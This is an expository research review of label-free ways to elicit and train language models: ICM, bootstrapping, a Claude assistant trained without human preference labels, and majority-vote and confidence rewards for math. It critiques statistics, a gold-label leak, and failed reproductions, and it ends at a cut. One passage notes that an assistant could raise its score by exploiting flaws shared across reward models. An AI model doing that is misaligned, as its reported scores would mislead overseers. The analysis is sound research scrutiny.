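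A paired test would be more sensitive because both models answered the same questions. It ignores the pairs that both models got right or both got wrong. If only the ICM model is right on b pairs and only the human-label model is right on c pairs, the test statistic is approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A lead of 2.5 points means that b − c is about 23. To reach the usual significance threshold of z = 1.96, b + c, the number of pairs on which exactly one model is right, must be at most about 140, or 15% of the test set. If it is 20%, z is only 1.7. Calculating z requires each model's answer to every question, but the paper gives only the totals. Errors in the gold labels limit the score any model can reach and also tend to make a real difference between two models look smaller.

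### People and models guessing an author's gender

The author-gender task gives better evidence that a model can beat people, because the bloggers' own statements determine the right answer. Wen and colleagues say they chose it to study an ability that base models already have, not to improve it. Through Upwork, they hired five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. These annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while the model trained on ICM's labels was right 79.7% of the time.

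With only 100 pairs, the annotators' true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%, still well below the model's. Pooling their votes probably wouldn't match the model either. If annotators average 60% individually and their errors are independent, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time.

The annotators also labeled 48 training pairs, with an accuracy of 53.8%, barely better than chance. Prompting the model with these labels worked much worse than prompting it with ICM's. Unsupervised labels clearly beat human ones here, but people rarely have to guess a stranger's gender from a blog post. Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually know more about their task.

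### Labels with the same accuracy but different errors

ICM's labels work almost as well as gold labels even though some of them are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether this is because base models aren't sensitive to wrong labels. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with random errors, then put each set into many-shot prompts. ICM's labels did substantially better in every comparison.

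*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of tests, which compared ICM's labels with other labels of equal accuracy on six models and four datasets about differing human opinions and preferences. ICM's labels did better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. In the remaining one, the weakest model was close to chance with every kind of label. ICM's labels also beat the human ones in several combinations.

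Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they are closer to the model's understanding of the task. A random error contradicts the pattern in the other examples, and such errors have little chance to average out in a prompt with about 160 examples. ICM's errors are more likely to occur where the model judges helpfulness or truth differently from the gold label. The model would probably make similar mistakes on the test anyway, so including them in the prompt does little extra harm.

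This differs from reward modeling on large datasets, where random errors tend to average out and consistent errors are the most harmful. If the explanation is right, ICM's labels help a model apply what it has already learned but can't correct mistakes in what it learned.

### Simpler methods that close most of the gap

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a re-examination of ICM on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. One of the researchers, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original paper. They used the same datasets and similar settings to find out which of five parts of ICM mattered:

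1. It puts a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt, which shows the model what the task looks like.
2. It uses the model's earlier labels as examples when labeling more data, which is called bootstrapping.
3. It may label easy examples first, because it can reject labels that lower the score.
4. It makes the labels logically consistent.
5. It searches for labels that are mutually predictable.

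The researchers built simple methods from the first four parts and left out the search for mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues consider the most important part. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

gap closed = (method − no examples) / (gold labels − no examples).

On GSM8K, four examples with random labels gave about 61% accuracy, roughly 10 points higher than no examples. Gold labels gave about 68%, a gain of roughly 17 points, so random labels provided about 59% of that gain.

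| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. In the fine-tuning column, the model trained on labels it had produced with the method. The gap there is between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels.

Examples with random labels can help because they still show the model what kind of claim to judge and that the answer should be "True" or "False". On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of prompts with gold labels, so prompting on Alpaca is a poor way to compare label quality.

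On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, accurate labels still help, and bootstrapping provides them in three steps:

1. The model labels a random part of the training data without any examples.
2. The researchers put eight of these labeled examples in each prompt, half "True" and half "False", and the model labels another part of the data.
3. They put 128 of the newly labeled examples in each prompt for the test questions.

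For fine-tuning, they added a round with 32 examples per prompt and trained the model on the resulting labels. They did this in batches of 512 examples, training the model on each batch before it labeled the next, and went through the training data three times.

More rounds or longer prompts improved prompting accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. Using only the most confident labels as examples helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after further rounds, so labeling easy examples first doesn't seem essential.

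### Why consistency helps

Suppose a model assigns the following truth scores to three solutions to a math problem, where a score above zero means "True". The numbers are invented.

| Solution | Final answer | Truth score | Label on its own | Label after the consistency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 0.4 | True | True |
| Second | 18 | −0.1 | False | True |
| Third | 24 | 0.3 | True | False |

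Shrivastava and colleagues find the solution with the highest score. If that score is above zero, they label that solution and all others with the same final answer "True", and the rest "False". This uses the model's most confident judgment to correct its less confident ones.

On Alpaca, the rule also corrects a tendency to agree with everything. The model judges two claims about each pair of answers, that A is better and that B is better. If it answers "True" to both, it is right half the time, however well it can tell the answers apart. If it gives "True" a probability of 80% for one claim and 70% for the other, choosing the more probable claim uses a difference that the separate labels discard. This may partly explain why a model with 50% accuracy on Alpaca labeled the data so much better after a simple correction.

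Fine-tuning on such corrected labels almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, even without bootstrapping or examples in the prompt. The researchers applied the rule only to the training data. At test time, it would require several candidate answers to each question, which may not be available.

Mutual predictability could still be the reason ICM works, because bootstrapping chooses each label based on earlier labels and so can make labels more mutually predictable without measuring it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats both methods as ways of increasing coherence. The re-examination does suggest that the compute-intensive search is unnecessary on these benchmarks. The researchers also compared an ICM-inspired way of training probes with CCS on a few datasets. They performed about equally well, often close to a probe trained on gold labels.

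The next study by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), used bootstrapping instead of ICM because bootstrapping had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

### What happens with more training data

Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task, but GSM8K and Alpaca each have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points. Their unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases not at all.

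Some of the unsupervised runs fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. In these runs, the model kept producing new labels as it trained, so its mistakes could affect later labels. Labeling all the data once before training prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still gave no improvement with bootstrapping or random examples.

Shrivastava and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between bringing out abilities a model already has and teaching it new ones. A few thousand labels are enough to show a base model which of its abilities to use. Further gold labels can teach it things it hasn't learned, but labels it generates itself mostly repeat the answers it would already give.

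This matters most for the claim that ICM beats human labels on Alpaca. The larger Alpaca training set appears to use the dataset's ordinary human labels, with one annotator per pair. If training on these labels also added 10 points in the original setup, accuracy would rise from 65.5% to about 75%, well above ICM's 68.0%. Nobody has tested ICM on 30,000 examples, so it might improve too, but the results for similar methods make a large gain unlikely.

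Collecting 30,000 human labels would cost $3,000 to $21,000 at the prices Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimated. ICM's advantage on Alpaca may therefore apply mainly when human labels are scarce, such as on tasks that require rare expertise.

### Gold labels in the TruthfulQA rule

ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA also used information from the gold labels. Wen and colleagues write that, under this rule, two different answers can't both be true. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually groups the answers to each question by their gold labels. All correct answers must get the same label, and all incorrect answers must get the opposite one.

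Grouping the answers this way makes the task much easier, even though it doesn't identify which group is correct. Six answers to one question normally allow 64 combinations of labels. With the groups fixed, only two remain, so one easy answer can determine the labels of the other five. If the model judged each of five answers correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, pooling its judgments across the groups would raise its accuracy to 84%.

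Sometimes the grouping is enough to determine the label. One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host a national government, and four of its listed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. At most one of these can be correct, so if all four must have the same label, that label must be "False".

Removing the gold labels from the data file, as the original researchers did, would not fix the leak if the file still recorded the groups. The 90.9% accuracy is a fair measure of how well the trained model judged new answers, since the model judged each one separately. But its training labels were partly supervised, so the result doesn't show that a fully unsupervised method can match gold labels on TruthfulQA. The leak may also explain some of ICM's 9-point lead over GPT-4o's labels.

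Random examples and plain bootstrapping both improved accuracy on TruthfulQA without using the consistency rule. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 13 points. The leak therefore can't account for all of the improvement from unsupervised methods.

### A space at the end of the prompt

The prompts in the original code ended with an extra space. Llama processes text in chunks, usually a word together with the space before it. In its training text, a separate space is therefore rarely followed by a word but often by a number. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but gives a distance in kilometers if there is a space after "is".

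Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labeled ones. The original experiments therefore probably understated what a base model can do with a simple prompt, which made ICM's improvement look larger. The space may have lowered ICM's accuracy too. Shrivastava and colleagues used the better prompts for their own methods but compared them with the published ICM figures, so their results can't show exactly how ICM and bootstrapping compare.

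The results differed most on author gender. Wen and colleagues had reported an accuracy of about 65% without examples and 80% with gold labels, a gap of 15 points. The re-examination found about 75% and 78%, a gap of 3 points. The researchers think the prompt format may be part of the reason but aren't sure. Simple bootstrapping with either consistency or confident labels matched gold labels on this task. The base model still clearly beat the human annotators, but it didn't need ICM or any labels to do so.

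Wen and colleagues also originally cited the low starting accuracy as evidence that Llama hadn't memorized the benchmarks, since a model trained on the answers should do better than chance. They added that they had changed the format of the GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions. But the low accuracy is weak evidence, because a model that had memorized the answers could still do badly because of the format or an extra space.

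### Attempts to run ICM again

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM's labels with the original code. On Alpaca, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. On author gender, accuracy reached about 65% and then gradually fell to 60%. The original researchers confirmed that they had used the same settings, and other researchers told the team they had run into similar problems.

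Stopping the algorithm at its peak would have produced good labels on Alpaca, but finding the peak requires gold labels. The failed runs show that the public code and settings aren't enough to reproduce the published results reliably. The published figures may still be correct, because a difference in software or data could have caused the collapse.

ICM was also slow. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four Nvidia H200 chips. Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples from the same dataset when its prompts held up to 128 examples, and only a few minutes when they were shorter.

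Wen, the lead researcher on ICM, argues in forum comments that unsupervised and weakly supervised methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime." He doesn't address the failed runs or the TruthfulQA leak there.

### Later tests by other researchers

Other researchers have had more success with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used it to label moral judgments with four open models. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments about everyday behavior, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. This is good evidence that the algorithm doesn't always collapse.

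They also tested ICM on ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several kinds of moral reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on everyday moral judgments rose from 65% without examples to 86% with ICM, but on questions about which outcome is more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60%. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels on most tasks. However, the paper says the human-label comparison started from chat models, while ICM started from base models, so the labels weren't the only difference.

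In both datasets, the correct label is again the one people agree on. ETHICS also excludes ambiguous examples, in some cases keeping only those on which four of five annotators agreed. ICM's accuracy therefore measures how well a base model can reproduce common moral opinions, and it might be much lower on questions that divide people.

In a third test, Alizadeh and colleagues checked whether models affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. ICM failed in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. But the expected answer appears to be "True" for every statement. Mutual predictability favors giving every example the same label, so ICM could do well on this test without being less biased.

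*Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), an article on the Hugging Face website, describes a new implementation of ICM that improved two small models' scores on a set of 500 math problems. One of them, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The article doesn't report how accurate the labels were, so it doesn't confirm ICM's original benchmark results.

In a 2026 Anthropic study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out safety research, two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods. One was a simpler unsupervised method that trained a small Qwen base model on labels it had produced without examples. On a chat dataset, the humans' best result across the four methods closed 23% of the gap between a weaker model's performance and what a stronger model could achieve. The automated researchers later closed 97%. The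 human result is far below the 83–100% that bootstrapping with consistency achieved on the ICM benchmarks, though the two studies measured different gaps and used different models.

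## Training an assistant without human preference labels

Flaws in the labels can do more damage when a model has to write answers, as an assistant does, than when it only has to label examples, as in the benchmark tests. The ICM researchers therefore trained a Claude assistant using ICM's labels and compared it with an otherwise identical assistant trained on human labels. The unsupervised assistant did better in the version of the experiment published in June 2025, but the two tied in the January 2026 revision, which used a stronger model.

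### The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment

The revised experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers put together 5,000 pairs of answers and described the task in one sentence: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B."
2. The base model of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the pairs with the version of ICM that learns by fine-tuning.
3. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels for the same pairs. They call the human labels "production-grade", meaning good enough for Anthropic's commercial models.
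4. They trained one assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes (an episode is one attempt at a prompt). The prompts were a mix of math, code and instruction-following tasks.

Both assistants then answered the prompts in RewardBench, and Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the answers. The researchers did not use RewardBench's own pairs of answers, so the reward model also scored the math and code answers, although math answers can be checked against a key and code can be tested by running it.

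The two assistants scored about the same on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety, and the one trained on human labels did better on math and code, so a test with more programming would have favored human labels. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better on math and code, where an answer is usually right or wrong. That would fit the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a judge trained on human labels also did better on reasoning than one trained on synthetic pairs.

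The unsupervised assistant also learned 2.5 times as fast on ordinary and difficult chat prompts, so it would need 100,000 episodes to reach the level that the assistant trained on human labels reached in 250,000. One likely reason is that ICM picks labels that the base model can predict easily, so a reward model built from the same base model can fit them easily and separate good answers from bad ones by a wide margin. Random errors in human labels shrink this margin, so the assistant changes more slowly. If so, the speed is good evidence that ICM's labels were consistent but weaker evidence that they were correct.

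Memorization is less of a worry here than on the public benchmarks. The researchers say the assistant's training data was certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data. But they trained only one assistant with each reward model, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### Reward models with more and fewer labels

The researchers also tested the reward models on RewardBench directly, using two base models and two amounts of data.

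| Base model | ICM labels, 512 pairs | ICM labels, 5,000 pairs | Lead of 5,000 ICM labels over 512 human labels | ICM against human labels, 5,000 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | 15.2% | ICM slightly ahead |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | 6% | Human labels ahead |

They present the fourth column as ICM's advantage when human labels are scarce. This is a fair comparison for a developer who has plenty of unlabeled pairs but can afford few labels, though it gives ICM almost ten times as many examples. For Sonnet, ICM's 6% lead implies that the reward model trained on 512 human labels scored 73% to 75%, depending on whether the lead is relative or in percentage points. ICM scored 74% with the same number of pairs, so its advantage on Sonnet seems to come from having more data. On Haiku, ICM was ahead even with equal amounts of data.

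With 5,000 human labels, the Sonnet reward model reached 66% on two difficult parts of the test, one on chat and one on math, where most of the others were close to chance. This supports Shrivastava and colleagues' distinction between bringing out what a model already knows and teaching it something new.

The unsupervised Sonnet reward model was less accurate than the human-supervised one, but the assistants trained on the two models did equally well. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with AI-judge labels. Reinforcement learning may work just as well with a somewhat less accurate reward model, or the scorer may have favored the unsupervised assistant.

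### From a win to a tie

Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the first version in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog. Almost every part of the experiment changed between the two versions.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base of the reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Base of the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Scorer | Preference model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
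| Comparison of assistants | Share of head-to-head comparisons won | Scores on RewardBench prompts |
| More accurate reward model | Unsupervised | Human-supervised |
| Better assistant | Unsupervised | Equal on average |

The stronger base model is the most plausible reason for the change. In the revision's reward-model tests, ICM led slightly on Claude 3.5 Haiku but lost on Claude 4 Sonnet, even though each comparison used the same pairs for both kinds of label. The change of scorer can't explain this, because these tests were scored against RewardBench's own gold labels.

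Between these two models, the trend went against the main argument for unsupervised labels, which is that they should overtake human labels as models improve. The researchers still expect unsupervised methods to win once models are far better than people at the task, as models already are at guessing a blogger's gender. The trend and the prediction could both be right if a stronger model gets more out of good human labels until its own judgment is better than the annotators'. Two models are too few to tell where that point lies, and it probably differs between chat and math.

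### What the scorer learned from

In both versions, a model that Anthropic had trained to judge answers evaluated the assistants. If that model learned from the same source as one of the assistants, it could favor that assistant even if the two were equally good.

The Opus scorer probably learned from both human and AI labels. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 using human feedback, training for selected character traits, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation and model-generated data among Anthropic's data sources.

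If the scorer was trained mostly on human labels, it would share the human-supervised assistant's standards, including its errors. For example, if Anthropic's annotators tended to overrate confident claims like the false sudoku reply, the scorer would too, and an assistant that avoided such claims would lose points. A tie would then be an impressive result for ICM, because the test would have favored the human-supervised assistant.

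If the scorer learned mostly from AI labels, it is biased toward ICM instead. Its preferences would come largely from Claude models applying written principles about good behavior. ICM's labels come from a Claude base model's understanding of "helpful, harmless, and honest", which is probably similar. The two methods could then tie even if human labels were better.

Such a tilt can be large. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared public datasets, training on GPT-4's labels improved predictions of GPT-4's ratings far more than it improved agreement with answer keys.

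With a mixture of labels, the scorer's bias could differ by subject. If Anthropic used AI labels mainly for chat and safety, and human labels or automatic checks for math and code, the scorer would be biased toward each assistant on the same prompts where that assistant did better. This split is a guess, but it would produce the published pattern even if the assistants were equally good.

One benefit of using a separate scorer is that an assistant can't raise its final test score by exploiting flaws found only in its own reward model. Exploiting flaws common to Claude-based reward models would still raise its score.

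### Predicting the views of different groups

The assistant experiment treats "helpful, harmless, and honest" as if it meant the same thing to everyone. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* tests whether ICM can instead recover the views of particular groups. Shi Feng, one of its three authors, also worked on the original ICM paper.

The base model uses ICM to label claims about a group, such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". The chat version of the same model then gets these labeled claims in its prompt and answers new questions about the group. Humans don't label these claims, but the chat model has already been through a developer's usual post-training.

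The results below are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the largest of six models.

| Dataset | Task | Whose judgments are the gold labels | No examples | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Predict a country's most common answer | Survey respondents in 13 countries | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Predict the majority answer of Democrats, Republicans or independents | Members of a Pew Research survey panel | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
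| Persona-Tailoring | Pick the answer that a type of user prefers | Preferences in an earlier dataset, sorted by inferred user type | – | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | Write an answer that represents a political group | An AI judge, scoring from 0 to 5 | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

ICM's labels did about as well as gold labels even though many of them were wrong. On GlobalOpinionQA, their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. The paper attributes the labels' performance to their coherence, meaning that they fit together as one set of views. To test this, the researchers randomly changed ICM's labels, which made them less coherent but kept their accuracy within half a point.

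On GlobalOpinionQA, the effect of coherence is smaller than the paper claims. According to the text, ICM beat the accuracy-matched labels by roughly eight points, and those labels performed the same as no examples. But in the results table, the accuracy-matched labels averaged 67.0%, which is 4.7 points below ICM and 3.1 points above no examples. ICM's lead also varied across the four parts of the data, from zero to 8.5 points. Coherence still helped in nearly every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

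Smaller models did worse on this dataset. Only the largest Llama matched gold labels, while most of the others got half to two-thirds of the improvement from gold labels. The weakest model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets. ICM beat gold labels in eight of the 24 combinations.

Averages also hide differences between groups. ICM improved accuracy a lot for Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Among the American groups, accuracy for independents did not improve significantly. The paper suggests that groups with little presence in the pretraining text benefit least.

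For the three countries with the worst results, the researchers added one correct answer to each of the four parts of the data, choosing the question where ICM was least certain. ICM's other labels then had to be consistent with that answer. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when the researchers picked the questions at random and 37% with another common selection method. For Indonesia, it reached 61%, compared with 54% for both alternatives.

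It is surprising that four labels could matter so much. They may have kept the search from settling on the wrong set of views, but search results can also vary by chance, and the researchers ran all these tests with a single random seed. Repeating the tests with other seeds would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right questions.

The survey datasets also reduce each group to its most common answer, so a country split 55 to 45 gets the same label as one split 95 to 5. A model can score 100% without representing the minority in any country.

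### Matching common moral judgments

In their tests of moral judgment, Alizadeh and colleagues also compared ICM with chat models, chat models given many human-labeled examples, and chat models fine-tuned on human labels.

Without examples in the prompt, the Llama chat models were about 8 points more accurate than the base models on Norm Bank. Human-labeled examples in the prompt helped the chat models only a little, and ICM beat both. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. On ETHICS, ICM's own labels were more accurate than every alternative except fine-tuning on human labels.

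The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved as unevenly with ICM as the smaller Llama had. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgments, but only from 49% to 60% on which of two experiences is more pleasant. The largest Llama reached 94% on questions of duty and justice and 82% on pleasantness. One pleasantness question describes an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother who either giggled whenever he was caught or got tired enough to nap without whining. A child and a tired parent might well choose differently, so some of the remaining errors may be differences of opinion.

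Norm Bank's creators describe its gold labels as a record of what the crowdworkers thought, not a standard of right and wrong. The labels in ETHICS come from English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and from votes on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. These groups probably resemble the people who wrote much of the models' pretraining text, which makes the test unusually favorable to ICM. The Nigerian results above suggest that ICM would do worse at predicting the moral views of people less represented online.

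The two datasets also overlap, because Norm Bank includes everyday judgments from ETHICS. Good results on both are therefore less than two independent confirmations.

The human-rights test uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its standard. Half the statements say that a group *has* a right, and half say that it *should have* it. All the models made far fewer errors on the "should" statements. Alizadeh and colleagues count every rejected statement as a sign of bias, but a model may be factually correct when it rejects the statement that a persecuted group has a certain right. The "should" statements are a better test of moral judgment, and the models had less room to improve on them.

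### What people supplied and what remains untested

The Claude experiment removed human preference labels from one step, the training of the reward model. People still designed the task, chose the prompts, built the scorer, and decided that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty should count as a single quality. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM doesn't remove the need for human input such as a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles), because it gives developers limited control over how the model behaves. Their revised paper suggests running ICM separately for each principle in a constitution, with people checking that the model interprets each one as intended.

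Cost is a weak reason to leave out human labels. At the prices Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimated, labeling 5,000 pairs costs $500 to $3,500, though production-grade labels may cost more. The stronger reason is that people can't reliably judge some tasks. But the experiment used ordinary assistant tasks, which annotators can judge fairly well, so it didn't test ICM on the tasks where it would be most useful.

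Human raters could compare the two assistants' answers without knowing which was which, as they did for Lee and colleagues. This would reduce the dependence on Anthropic's scorer. About 800 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 55–45 preference. For math and code, answer keys and test programs would be better than human raters or a reward model.

No outside group has repeated the experiment at this scale. An exact replication would require Anthropic's base model, training data and human labels, but researchers could run a similar experiment with an open base model and public preference pairs. They should also train a third assistant on labels from a simpler method. Simple methods did nearly as well as ICM on the benchmarks, so the tie with human labels may not depend on ICM's search.

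It is also unknown how the unsupervised assistant behaves on requests unlike those in its training and tests, such as long conversations or attempts to persuade it to do something harmful. A base model's concept of "harmless" might match the intended one on ordinary prompts and differ only on rare ones. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to stress-test unsupervised methods, and none of the methods they tried did reliably well.

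## Learning mathematics without answer keys

In the ICM experiments on GSM8K, the model only judged finished solutions. Other label-free methods train a model to solve the problems itself, and are compared with training on an answer key rather than on annotators' labels. The standard approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives an answer 1 point if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. A good key contains almost no errors, so when a label-free method's answer differs from the key, it is nearly always wrong. On the same problems, such a method can therefore at best approach the results of training on the key, but it also works on problems that have no key.

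### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the answers it gives most often. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because they train on the test questions themselves, without the answers:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the label, even if it has less than half of the votes.
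3. The researchers keep 32 of the solutions. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then votes again.

Step 4 pushes a solution up or down by an amount that depends on the solution's reward minus the average reward for that problem. Here are two invented problems with eight solutions each. The first asks for 17 × 6, and the second asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The right answer to the second is $50, but six of the eight solutions add 20% to $40 and get $48.

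| Problem | Answer | Push with majority vote | Push with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 | 102, six times (right) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 17 × 6 | 92 and 112 (wrong) | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Shirt | $48, six times (wrong) | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shirt | $50, twice (right) | −0.75 | +0.75 |

Training on the majority vote produces the same update as training on the answer key for the first problem, but the exact opposite update for the second. There, it makes the shared error more common and the right answer rarer.

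He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If the most common answer has probability p, the best response to one round of rewards raises it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 75% rises to 89% after one full round and 96% after two. Real training moves only part of the way each time. But as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong.

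A wrong label does less harm when the model's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and only two agree. The vote mistakenly rewards those two, but the other six correctly get nothing. Zuo and colleagues observed this on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The vote initially found the right answer to 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

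That 92% is only about five percentage points higher than the accuracy of a reward that would teach the model nothing. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started with an accuracy of 12.9% on these problems, so giving every solution a reward of zero would be correct about 87% of the time.

### Results on the test questions and on new ones

The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after TTRL. AMC is another set of competition problems, and MATH-500 has 500 problems at five levels of difficulty.

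| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

Because the model trains on the test questions, it should be compared with a model trained on the same questions with their answers. Zuo and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and found that the two learning curves nearly coincided. The model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, so it did more than converge on answers to particular questions.

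Part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level, probably because it was failing to finish or to present its answers properly. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. TTRL seems to have fixed this, cutting the average to 624 tokens and raising accuracy on those problems to 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3% to only 39.2%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of relevant knowledge.

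In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, using either majority votes or an answer key, and measured its average accuracy on three separate competition sets. With the MATH training problems and with AIME problems from earlier years, the best accuracy from majority-vote training essentially matched the best from answer-key training. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, majority-vote training reached about 75% of the final accuracy of answer-key training.

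### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards the model's confidence instead. At each position in a solution, the model assigns a probability pⱼ to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Intuitor computes self-certainty as −(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ), averaged over all positions in the solution. Self-certainty is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probabilities become more unequal. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a value of 2.1. The training algorithm then favors the solutions with the highest self-certainty among those written for the same problem.

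Entropy minimization is a closely related method. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with first studying it in the tuning of language models. Entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, measures uncertainty about the next token, and the reward is higher when entropy is lower. Entropy is 0.17 in the four-token example, compared with 1.39 if all four tokens were equally likely. It depends mainly on the likely tokens, while self-certainty also depends on how improbable the unlikely ones are. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that an entropy reward improved models from several families on math and science questions. The largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that started at or near zero because they often failed to follow the instructions.

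Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 MATH problems and compared Intuitor with training on an answer key. They also ran majority voting on the larger model. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Before | Answer key | Majority vote | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
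| Qwen2.5-3B, LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 9.0 | 56.0 | – | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 74.7 | – | 71.1 |

On mathematics, models trained with majority voting matched those trained with an answer key or came within a point of them, while models trained with Intuitor scored 2 to 4 points below the answer-key models. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so each score on it has a standard error of about 2 points, and the gaps on that test could be due to chance.

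On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor was the only method that helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it carries over better to other tasks because it rewards the whole solution, not only the final answer. The smaller model's gain is again inflated by a low starting score. That model originally produced repetitive text, so its gain is not good evidence that it learned grade-school arithmetic from its own confidence.

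### Random rewards and leaked test problems

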